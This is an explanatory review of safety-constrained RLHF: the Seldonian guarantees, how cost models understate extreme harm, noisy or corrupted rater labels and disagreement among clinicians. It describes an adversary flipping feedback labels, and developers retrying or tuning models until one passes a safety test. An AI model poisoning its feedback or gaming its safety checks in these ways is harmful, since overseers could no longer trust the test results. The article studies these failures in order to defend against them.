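Suppose d = 0 and δ = 0.1, and the candidate's answers to 100 test prompts have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2.3. Then t is about 1.29, U is about −0.2, and the candidate passes. With only 25 test prompts and the same average, U would be about +0.1 and the algorithm would return nothing.

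Step 2 is pessimistic so that the candidate is likely to pass the test in step 3. Training tries many versions of a model, and some look safe on the training data by luck, so a candidate that only just met the limit there would often fail on new prompts. Chittepu and colleagues therefore multiply the two parts of K by 4 and 2, values they found by experiment. The guarantee depends only on the test in step 3.

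The framework counts "No Solution Found" as safe by definition. Chatbot developers can then keep the old model, but in a hospital, doctors would go on treating patients as before, with whatever risk that already carries.

### Why the proof works

If the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit, the model's true average predicted cost E[Ĉ] is above d. The model also passed the test, so the upper bound U is at or below d, and E[Ĉ] is greater than U. The probability that E[Ĉ] exceeds U is at most δ, so the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit with probability at most δ.

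The argument works because the test prompts were not used to produce the candidate, which makes their scores independent and unbiased measurements of E[Ĉ]. It assumes nothing about how well the training went, so the same test would be valid for a candidate from any source.

With δ = 0.1, the guarantee covers 90% of all runs, including those that return no model. It does not mean that 90% of the models developers receive will be within the limit. If training went so badly that every candidate slightly exceeded the limit, about 90 out of 100 runs would return nothing, and the guarantee would still hold even though the 10 or so models returned by the other runs would all break the limit.

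### What 30 trials can show

Chittepu and colleagues tested their method on three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they compared their method with Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts, using another language model as the judge. The judge rated the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated the answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. The rest were ties.

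To check the guarantee, they ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model, with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training examples per run. No run returned a model that broke the limit. The runs were not fully independent, because they all drew their examples from the same pool. If they had been, zero failures in 30 runs would put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 9.5%, just under the 10% that the theorem allows. Every candidate passed its test, so the experiment did not show that the test can catch an unsafe one.

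A second experiment compared the two methods at five limits, from 0 down to −12, using 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. This was a single trial, which says little about how often either method would fail. (The published proof and pseudocode compare U with zero, so for any other limit the test must first subtract d from the costs.)

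Both experiments counted a model as safe if its average predicted cost was within the limit, so neither could reveal an error in the cost model.

### When the cost model understates harm

The candidate that passed had an average predicted cost of −0.5 and an upper bound of −0.2. If the cost model understates harm by 0.6 on average, the candidate's true average cost is +0.1, which is above the limit of 0 even though the proof is sound and developers applied it correctly. To cover real harm, developers would also need an upper bound of at most 0.2 on the average understatement.

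Errors of this kind are likely because cost models don't always match human raters' judgements. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model agreed with the raters' safe and unsafe labels on 95.6% of test answers. Agreement was about 85% in the next two rounds, when the data included prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers. The cost model agreed with the raters about three times in four on which of two answers was more harmful.

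A further problem with the method of Chittepu and colleagues is that nothing in the training ties a cost of zero to the point where people start to call an answer unsafe. They trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues had used. The test therefore shows that the average cost is below a zero point that raters did not set.

Including the labels does not fully solve this either. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) points out that five answers to a prompt come with five labels but ten possible comparisons. The comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer's cost above zero just because another answer is even more harmless. Pandit and colleagues also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. It scored one refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called the request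 "dangerous and unethical". That error only makes a chatbot less useful, but a harmful answer in calm language may get a low cost for the same reason.

Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model only on yes/no safety labels, and it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. It is unclear whether this is the better choice overall, because Dai and colleagues had found that using a plain safety classifier to supply the costs reduced harm much less than their combined model did.

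Pandit and colleagues also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the best policy within ε of the limit. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and ε is 0.1, the penalty weight must be at least 100. In practice they used a moderate weight without calculating the one the theorem requires. The theorem removes the need to tune a multiplier, but the limit still applies to the average cost and depends on the cost model.

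### Why comparisons miss extreme harm

A cost model can rank every case correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose the limit is an average of half an hour of dangerously low blood pressure per patient. Ninety-nine patients have none and one has 100 hours, so the true average is one hour, twice the limit. A cost model trained on comparisons only has to learn that the last patient did much worse than the others. Once it scores that patient about five points above them, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 99% chance that a rater will agree, and further training does little to widen the gap. If the model scores the 99 patients at −0.5 and the last one at +5, the average is about −0.45 and the policy appears safe.

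Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that this matters because harm is often heavy-tailed, meaning a few cases account for much of the total. One accident tends to lead to others. A robot that hits an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position afterwards, as is a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed.

Their remedy requires unsafe cases to score above a margin, such as 1, rather than just above zero, which stretches the upper end of the cost scale. They tested it on six simulated robot tasks in which the true cost was known. Policies trained with a standard Bradley-Terry cost model exceeded the true limit on five of the six. On one navigation task the average cost was 27 against a limit of 20, and on another it was 51 against 40. With the margin, the average cost was within the limit on all six tasks, including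 18.5 and 37.5 on those two. However, costs varied between runs, so some runs may still have exceeded the limit.

Li and colleagues prove that the margin makes the upper tail of predicted costs heavier, but not that it makes the tail heavy enough. The size of the margin has to suit the task, and raising it from 1 to 2 made the agent too cautious. With their method, nobody has to write down a cost function or a numerical limit. The limit still applies to an average, and the method assumes that human feedback contains no errors or inconsistencies.

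Their experiments also show why a cost model needs new labels during training. An agent searches for behaviour with a high reward and a low predicted cost, so it can drift towards cases where the cost model underestimates harm. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model only on data collected in advance, the final policies exceeded the limit on both tasks they checked, with average costs of 22.7 against 20 and 37.5 against 35. When they also collected some new labels on the agent's behaviour during training, the average costs fell below the limits, to 18.5 and 34.9.

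Developers can go further and have people score the answers in the final test, since the Seldonian framework does not require a cost model for this. If raters label 300 of the candidate's answers and find none unsafe, the rate of unsafe answers is at most 1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. This bound depends on the raters rather than the cost model. In medicine, it also covers predicted rather than observed harm, because a doctor who reads a recommended dose can only predict whether it will harm the patient.

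### Rare disasters, new prompts and repeated tests

Even with a perfect cost model, the theorem covers only the average cost. Suppose 98% of a model's answers have a cost of −1 and 2% have a cost of +20. The average cost is −0.58, which is below a limit of zero. In a test with 4,000 prompts, about 80 answers would be seriously harmful and the model would still pass easily. Developers who care about such answers can use the same test to check a chance constraint instead.

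Rare disasters can also make the statistical bound unreliable. The t-distribution gives an exact bound only if the average of the test scores follows a normal distribution. That is a good approximation for thousands of answers, but it can fail badly for small tests with rare, extreme costs. Suppose 5% of answers have a cost of +20 and the rest have a cost of −1. The true average is +0.05, so the model is unsafe. In a test with 50 prompts, the model passes if at most one extreme answer turns up, which happens about 28% of the time, even though the theorem's limit is 10%.

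Chittepu and colleagues offer an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not need a normal distribution but does require known upper and lower limits on the cost. It is also much more cautious. If costs run from −1 to +20, a model whose average cost is −0.58 needs about 1,500 test answers to pass. Developers could cap the cost, but then the test would count the worst disasters as no worse than the cap.

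The guarantee also assumes that people will keep sending the same mix of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful requests may become more common or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. For a sepsis agent, the equivalent would be a change in the patients who arrive or in how the hospital treats them before the agent takes over.

Finally, the theorem covers one candidate and one test, but developers whose model fails are likely to adjust it and try again. Suppose they produce ten candidates, each just over the limit with a 10% chance of passing. If every candidate gets a fresh set of test prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Reusing the same prompts may be worse, because developers who see the scores can tune the next candidate to that test. Developers can limit the total risk by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing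 δ by that number. For example, dividing δ = 0.1 across ten attempts gives each one δ = 0.01 and keeps the total risk at most 10%. If the attempts share a test set, this works only if developers learn nothing from a failed test except that it failed.

### Learning from raters without a cost model

A fitted cost model can be wrong, so some researchers do without one. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) calculate cost differences from raters' votes instead. If 73% of raters consider treatment A safer than treatment B, the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 gives a cost difference of one point. The algorithm uses this difference directly, so it doesn't need a model to predict scores for new cases. Raters also judge whether a single treatment is acceptable, and the algorithm converts the share who say yes into a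 distance from the limit.

The algorithm then uses the Lagrangian method to update the policy and the multiplier. Liu and colleagues prove that average performance approaches the best the limit allows and the average violation approaches zero. The remaining error shrinks with more training rounds, more raters per question and longer observation of each treatment.

This removes the fitted reward and cost models, but the limit still applies to an average. The proof also allows errors in one training round to cancel errors in another, which Müller and colleagues criticised, and it assumes a finite set of possible states.

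The algorithm also needs the exact relationship between raters' votes and harm. Liu and colleagues assume that raters split evenly over a treatment that is exactly on the limit. If lenient raters accept such a treatment 60% of the time, the algorithm calculates a safety margin of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, when the true margin is zero. Adding raters would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

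The number of judgements needed is a practical obstacle. One of the two algorithms that Liu and colleagues propose needs comparisons for every action in every state. Their test problem had 10 states, 4 actions and simulated raters. The 750-state sepsis model from the previous section has 18,750 combinations of state and action, so asking 64 raters about each combination once would require 1.2 million answers to each question in every round of training.

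Their proof also allows unsafe policies during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second of the two algorithms with simulated raters. More than 66% of the policies it produced during training broke a limit on a small artificial problem, and 43.5% did when it trained a language model.

Chen and colleagues propose a method that, with high probability, keeps every policy it runs within the limit on average harm. It starts from a policy that developers already know is safe. In each round, it estimates the safety margin from raters' yes/no judgements and subtracts an allowance for error. It then restricts the next change so that the policy loses at most half of its remaining margin. The guarantee also covers the slightly altered versions of the policy that the method must run to find out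 which changes raters prefer.

No policy broke a limit in the experiments. The language model's helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the algorithm that kept breaking the limit. The method therefore removes the unsafe policies during training but reduces performance somewhat. It still limits only average harm and requires a known relationship between votes and harm, and it also requires a safe starting policy. For sepsis, the starting policy might imitate current care, but someone would first have to show that it meets the limit.

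The language model experiment adjusted only eight parameters but used about 79 million yes/no safety judgements, from 256 simulated raters for each of 1,024 answers in each of 300 rounds. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, the main term in the number of judgements grows 256-fold each time developers halve the acceptable gap from the best safe policy. The simulated raters voted exactly as the theory assumes, using the Safe RLHF cost model's output as the true level of harm.

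### Ruling out individual actions with yes/no labels

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) applies the safety limit to every action rather than to an average. An expert labels an action in a particular state as safe or unsafe, and the agent must never take an unsafe one, even during training. The algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set of possible safety rules and discards any that contradict a label. The agent may take an action only if all the remaining rules classify it as safe. Otherwise it falls back on a policy already known to be safe.

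Suppose one unit of insulin is safe above a certain glucose level, but nobody knows that level. An expert has labelled the unit safe at 180 mg/dL and unsafe at 90. The agent may give it at 180 or above. Between 90 and 180, the unit is safe under some of the cutoffs that fit the expert's labels and unsafe under others, so the agent must withhold it. If a patient's glucose is 150, the agent gives no insulin and afterwards asks the expert whether the unit would have been safe. If the expert says yes, the agent may give it at 150 or above in future.

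SABRE deliberately steers towards states where the rules disagree, using only policies it has already established as safe, because labels are most informative there. The number of labels it needs grows more slowly than the number of practice runs. It asks for labels only between runs, so the expert does not have to watch every action as it happens.

If its assumptions hold, SABRE never takes an unsafe action and always returns a safe policy, whereas the guarantees from Chittepu and Chen and their colleagues hold only with high probability. SABRE doesn't use a numerical cost or an average, and it doesn't need to model how raters vote, but it does require a fallback policy that is safe in every state. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a cleaning robot could stay still, or that an expert could take over. Sepsis treatment has no safe default like staying still, so the agent would have to hand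 over to a doctor, and the guarantee would then depend on that doctor being available and choosing well.

The guarantee also requires the true safety rule to be among those SABRE considers. If all of those rules leave out something that matters, the agent may give a dangerous dose, just as a shield with an incomplete model may allow one.

SABRE also assumes that the expert never makes a mistake. Suppose the unit is safe only above 140, but the expert labels it safe at 110. The agent will then give it to every patient above 110. Because SABRE asks only about cases where the remaining rules disagree, it will never ask about the levels between 110 and 140 again.

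## How far can feedback from non-experts and experts be trusted?

SABRE's guarantee can fail after a single wrong label, and the methods that tolerate wrong labels assume that raters err in a known way. Real raters misread cases, lack medical knowledge, and disagree about what good care is. How much these problems matter depends partly on how often raters are wrong, but more on whether they are wrong about the same things.

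### Random mistakes

Suppose a share p of raters prefers treatment A to treatment B, but a share e of all their labels comes out reversed at random, perhaps because people click the wrong button. A vote for A can then come from someone who prefers A and records it correctly, with probability (1 − e)p, or from someone who prefers B and records it wrongly, with probability e(1 − p). Adding the two gives

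observed preference for A = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.70 and e is 0.3, the observed preference for A is 0.58. A is still ahead, as it would be for any e below 0.5, so an agent with enough labels will still learn which treatment people prefer. But it will need roughly six times as many labels, because A's lead over 50% has shrunk from 20 points to 8.

Random mistakes distort the size of a difference more than its direction. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula turns a 70% preference into a gap of 0.85 points between the two scores, and a 58% preference into a gap of 0.32. When e is 0.3, the observed preference can't exceed 70%, however bad B is, so the fitted gap can't exceed 0.85. Random mistakes therefore make a cost model understate extreme harm even more than comparisons already do. Developers who know e can correct for this by solving the formula for p, but they rarely know it.

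Rare harms are also hard to tell apart from raters' random mistakes. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe and raters mislabel 5% of all answers. They will flag 5.9% as unsafe, but only about one in six of those will actually be unsafe.

### Mistakes that raters share

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to ask several people and take the majority. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, no matter how many raters there are.

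When most raters prefer the wrong answer, collecting more labels only adds confidence in that answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about chest pain. One answer says it is probably a strained muscle, and the other correctly says to call an ambulance. If 60% of lay raters prefer the reassuring answer, a panel of three will choose it by majority vote 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 will choose it 98% of the time. The error can't be detected from the labels alone, because a 60% preference based on a misconception looks the same as one based on good judgement.

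### How often physicians agree with each other and with users

For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,034 medical questions from public datasets in which people had compared two chatbot answers. Three physicians then judged each pair of answers again. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two of the three, picked at random, would agree about 70% of the time.

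Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa and related statistics correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. Two people choosing between two answers by coin toss agree half the time, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40. Lyu and colleagues report 0.47, which is slightly higher than 70% agreement would give with only two options. Both values count as moderate agreement.

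The physicians matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and everyone errs independently, these figures imply that each physician was right about 82% of the time and each user 66% to 72% of the time. A majority vote of three physicians would be right about 91% of the time.

Those estimates are too high if physicians share mistakes. Three physicians who learned the same outdated advice will agree with each other, which raises kappa even though they are all wrong. The comparison with users also doesn't entirely favor physicians, since users may have preferred an answer because they could understand it.

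### Giving better raters more weight

If some raters are more reliable than others, an agent can learn whom to trust. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a method for raters who judge each action as right or wrong. If a rater is correct with probability r, each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by r/(1 − r), and each disapproval divides the odds by the same amount. An approval therefore multiplies the odds by 9 when r = 0.9, but by only 1.5 when r = 0.6. If the odds start even, and a rater with r = 0.9 approves a dose while two with r = 0.6 reject it, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour, although a majority vote would reject the dose. A rater with r = 0.3 is wrong more often than right, so that person's approval counts against the action.

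The algorithm isn't given r in advance. It uses the weighted feedback to estimate which actions are right, then estimates each rater's reliability from how well their feedback matches those actions, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge. It also learns from an ordinary reward and requests feedback on the actions for which its estimates are least certain.

Erskine and colleagues tested the method on three virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. Without feedback, the patients' blood glucose was in the target range for 37%, 46% and 61% of the time during training. With feedback, the figures rose to 54%, 76% and 89%. The four raters were also simulated, using altered copies of an already trained policy with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3.

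The mathematics assumes that a rater is equally reliable on every case and that raters err independently. The first assumption fails if, for example, a cardiologist is excellent on heart failure but mediocre on insulin. Failure of the second is more dangerous. If three of four raters share a misconception, the algorithm will tend to treat their agreement as evidence of reliability and discount the fourth, who is right. The ordinary reward could correct this only if it already measures the harm that the raters have misjudged.

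### Labels that someone has corrupted

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) allows an adversary to see each label and decide whether to flip it, up to a maximum number of flips, so errors need not be random. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in areas where its estimates are still uncertain, because a false label does the most damage there. It also widens its margin of error to allow for the maximum number of flips.

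In Ni and Lai's setting, the agent tries to improve the average result among the worst share α of cases, the CVaR measure from earlier. They prove a bound on how far the agent falls short of the best policy over all of training. The part of the bound due to corruption grows in proportion to the number of flips and to 1/α. For an agent that focuses on the worst 5% of cases, that part is 20 times as large as for an agent that optimizes only the average, because the adversary can aim the flips at those cases.

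This protection requires a small, known upper limit on the number of flipped labels. If a fixed percentage of all labels is false, the corruption part of the bound grows as fast as the data and never averages out. In Ni and Lai's tests, the adversary flipped at most 80 of 6,000 labels, or 1.3%. At that level, when the algorithm already knew how actions affected the environment, a version that ignored corruption failed in all ten trials, because at some point its range of plausible rewards no longer included the real one. This never happened to the robust version. But the physicians in *ClinAlign* disagreed with users on more than 36% of pairs. The method could protect an agent against an occasional saboteur, but a misconception common among raters would produce more false labels than any realistic limit allows.

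Neither approach can identify a shared error from the labels alone. Someone has to supply correct answers for at least some cases, and in medicine that usually means asking experts.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts bring knowledge that lay raters lack, but they may still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented mental health messages. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, each psychiatrist independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, correctness and empathy.

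The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. By the usual guidelines, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent. Agreement was poor on all eight factors, with values from 0.087 to 0.295.

Raters disagreed most where mistakes could be most dangerous. Individual scores differed from the panel's average by about 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and by 0.57 for those involving self-harm. The lowest figure was 0.46, for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures is modest on a five-point scale but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

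The low reliability may come partly from a lack of variety in the answers. One psychiatrist's scores on the two harm factors averaged above 4.7 out of 5. When nearly all the scores are alike, even small disagreements make up much of the variation.

That doesn't explain the factor with the worst agreement, which was whether the chatbot made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to provide therapy.

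The interviews revealed wider differences of the same kind. One psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another cared more about whether the answer would lead the user to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if the user then closed the chat. The third wanted answers to take account of the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues argue that these are all legitimate clinical philosophies, so the disagreement is not measurement error.

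A larger panel would make the average rating more reliable. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, the average of about eight psychiatrists like these would have an overall reliability of 0.75, and reaching that level on the factor for the chatbot's limits would take about 32. But a reproducible average is not necessarily a sensible standard. If half the panel rates an answer 4 and the other half rates it 2, the average is 3, a rating nobody gave, and it would shift if the researchers recruited more psychiatrists who hold one of the two views.

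Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't show how common such disagreement is. Each rated every answer only once, so it is unknown whether they would have given the same ratings a second time. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who were almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. Although the poll was informal, it suggests that the original panel's disagreement was not a fluke.

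### Preferred answers can still be unsafe

A much larger project found that language models clinicians often preferred could still fail often on harmfulness and accuracy. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 comparisons by 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries, collected on a platform called MOOVE. Clinicians chose which answer was better overall without knowing which model wrote it. They also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with −1 or −2 marking a clinically meaningful failure.

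Their later paper, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), extends the analysis to 26,804 comparisons. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%. Llama 3.3 came second to last in preference but failed in only 6.8%. Across the 12 models in the results, preference rank and failure rank are almost uncorrelated.

That comparison between models is weak evidence, because they were not all tested on the same cases. For example, only some were tested on images of heart tracings, where 87% of answers failed on accuracy. A fairer test uses the 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician both chose between two answers and scored them. Clinicians chose the answer they scored as less harmless in only 4.0% of these comparisons, and they scored the two answers as equally harmless in another 42%. When the scores differed,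 clinicians chose the answer with the higher harmlessness score about 93% of the time.

So these clinicians rarely preferred an answer they considered more dangerous. The larger problem is that a preference often contains no information about safety, because the two answers may be equally safe or equally dangerous. Elhassan and colleagues also found that what they call surface features (length, clarity and completeness) predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Calling completeness a surface feature is debatable, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe.

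The remedy was to reverse every vote in which the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, and then rank the models again. This changed the order, but the best of several unsafe models would still come first. The failure rates are more useful, provided that developers report them by specialty. About 38% of answers in pathology failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology.

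### Asking about safety separately

The MOOVE results support asking about harm separately from helpfulness, as Dai and colleagues did with Safe RLHF. Results for a psychotherapy chatbot also support this approach. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), the trained model beat the original model in nearly 100% of comparisons on overall preference, but in only about 54% on safety. Developers looking only at the overall result would have missed how little safety had improved.

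Asking raters about harm separately keeps style and helpfulness from hiding it, but doesn't make raters agree on what is harmful. Jafari and colleagues asked about harm separately, and the reliability of severity ratings was still only 0.186. The wording of the question also matters a great deal.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six mental health clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. The clinicians answered 30 specific questions about the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it had asked directly about suicidal thoughts when there were signs of risk, rather than scoring general qualities such as empathy. Their answers determined a rating on each of five dimensions, from "Best Practice" to "High Potential for Harm".

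Agreement in *VERA-MH* (2026) was far higher than among the three psychiatrists in Jafari's study. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.77, while theirs did not exceed 0.21 on any factor. On the factor about the chatbot's limits, it was −0.20, which is worse than chance. Agreement was also low on an earlier version of the suicide questions, for which 15 clinicians in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) gave matching ratings 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension. *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes the improvement partly to narrower questions in a fixed order.

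Some of the improvement may have other causes. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the questions, and received training beforehand and feedback between batches. Even so, the three clinicians assigned to each conversation did not all agree on a quarter of the ratings. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was also the most serious, with one choosing "Best Practice" and the other "High Potential for Harm".

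Precise questions can also produce agreement by settling a dispute in advance. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study disagreed about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI. The Spring Health rules rate leaving this out as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Clinicians can apply that rule consistently even if they think it is wrong, because they only have to agree on whether the chatbot followed it. The people who wrote the rule have already decided how much it matters. The study of these rules used simulated conversations, so it could not show whether chatbots that follow them prevent suicides.

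Bentley and colleagues also had language models apply the same questions as automated judges. One of them, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' majority with an alpha of 0.81, about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. But the four judges they tested missed between 15% and 23% of the clinicians' majority ratings of "High Potential for Harm". Running the same judge again would not have caught many of these errors, because each judge gave nearly the same ratings every time.

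### Rubrics written by physicians

Developers can also train an agent directly on written criteria. For each of the 7,034 questions in *ClinAlign*, a language model drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 items that a good answer should satisfy. One physician suggested corrections and a second checked them, and they repeated this until both agreed. Three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round. Lyu and colleagues then trained a small language model using the rubrics as the reward, and another language model checked each answer against each item.

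To measure the effect of the physicians' corrections, the researchers trained one copy of the model on the uncorrected draft rubrics and another on the corrected ones. The original model scored 40.6% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with its own grading criteria. Training on the drafts raised the score to 46.9%, and training on the corrected rubrics raised it to 51.0%. On the safety and ethics part of a second test, however, the drafts raised the score more, from 66.1% to 85.3%, compared with 81.7% for the corrected rubrics.

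Lyu and colleagues believe that the physicians' corrections made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but this result doesn't support that. It also doesn't show that the corrections made the model less safe, because a difference of less than four points between two training runs could be due to chance. The clearest finding is that detailed criteria helped a lot, whoever wrote them.

The rubrics don't remove the earlier disagreement. The language model drafted each rubric to fit the answer that most of the three physicians preferred, so where they had split two to one, the rubric started from the majority's view. The automated checker also makes errors, and it matched the reference grader on 87.6% of 11,446 sampled judgements.

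### Settling disputes when there is a right answer

In adjudication, experts review disputed labels and decide which is correct. This works well if the dispute is about a fact. *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether a language model can read a patient's notes and calculate a standard medical score, such as stroke risk. GPT-4, an older language model, had extracted the figures for the original answers, and fixed scripts had done the calculations.

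Ye and colleagues had a newer model work out each of the 1,047 test answers five times and kept the result if at least four attempts agreed. This produced 887 new labels, 32% of which differed from the originals. Physicians then calculated 50 of the most disputed scores without seeing either label. Their results matched the new label in 37 cases and the original in 10.

Many of the errors in the original labels were shared across patients. One script, for example, counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, twice for every patient it scored. To see how much the errors affected learning, Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a language model by RL on the original labels and another on the corrected labels. The second copy was 8.7 percentage points more accurate, measured against the corrected labels.

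Even here, some disputes had no single answer, because notes often covered several weeks of illness and the question didn't specify which day's values to use. Such cases need a better question, since more reviewers would not help.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have worked for their three psychiatrists, who had already discussed the scales and still differed over what a chatbot ought to do. More discussion might have produced agreement, but only by persuading someone to give up a defensible position. The results from Spring Health suggest that adjudication could have helped with part of the problem. The psychiatrists could have agreed on whether an answer contained a reminder that the chatbot was an AI. They would still have disagreed on whether leaving it out made the answer inadequate, and an adjudicator would have had no fact to check that could settle the question.

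### A separate model for each expert

Developers could also keep the disagreement and train a separate model of each expert's judgement. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they start rating, so that developers can see which approach each score reflects. A crisis line could then give more weight to the experts whose approach suits its users.

Learning from expert feedback requires the expert's judgement to be predictable, which it may not be. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate nine experts who scored business proposals. After training on a small number of examples, the models gave the expert's exact score between 22% and 46% of the time, depending on the expert. Under a different training method, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts when the model also received each expert's own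 description of how they assigned scores. The experts wrote these descriptions after scoring the proposals, so they may have described their reasoning inaccurately. Medical judgements may be easier to predict than opinions about business ideas, but the study provides no evidence that they are.

Separate models of each rater also help only if the disagreement depends on who is rating. That was clearly true of Jafari's psychiatrists, but in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and 81.8% remained unexplained. Most of those cases had only two graders, which makes patterns hard to find. Still, a model of each physician could have learned little from such data.

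If the separate models do work, developers still have to combine them in a safety limit. They could train a cost model for each expert and allow an answer only if every model rates it as acceptable. This protects users from a harm that only one expert recognises, but it gives the strictest expert a veto, and blocking an answer can also do harm in a mental health crisis. If an acceptable answer had to score at least 3 for making the chatbot's limits clear, one psychiatrist's ratings in Jafari's study would have blocked at least 92% of the answers.

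Jafari and colleagues also suggest using disagreement as a signal to bring in a person. The sepsis agent would refer a decision to a doctor whenever the experts' models disagree about a dose (a later section covers how well such reviews work). It would act alone only where the experts agree, though they could still all be wrong. There could also be a great many referrals, since the three physicians in *ClinAlign* were split on 45% of the questions.

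## Can an agent learn by trial and error without harming patients?

People can judge a treatment only if they know or can predict its effects. If nobody has given a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, experts can guess what it would do, but an agent can find out only by giving it. Safe exploration means learning about untried actions without causing unacceptable harm.

### Why trial and error alone cannot be safe

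Suppose two patients have identical measurements, and usual care keeps both alive but seriously ill. An untried dose would cure the first and kill the second, and no test can tell them apart until one of them receives it. An agent that gives the dose with probability p kills the second patient with probability p and withholds the cure from the first with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more for any p. More records of usual care don't help, because the patients differ only in their response to a dose that no record contains.

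*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a formal version of the problem with two environments. In one, action *a* earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In the other, the two actions are swapped, so no algorithm can do well in both.

Much of RL theory guarantees successful learning as measured by regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the reward the best policy would have earned. Total regret typically grows as the square root of the number of decisions. If each patient needs one decision and each unit of regret is an avoidable death, the agent might kill 100 of its first 10,000 patients and 1,000 of its first million. By this measure the agent is learning successfully, because the average falls from 1% to 0.1% and keeps falling.

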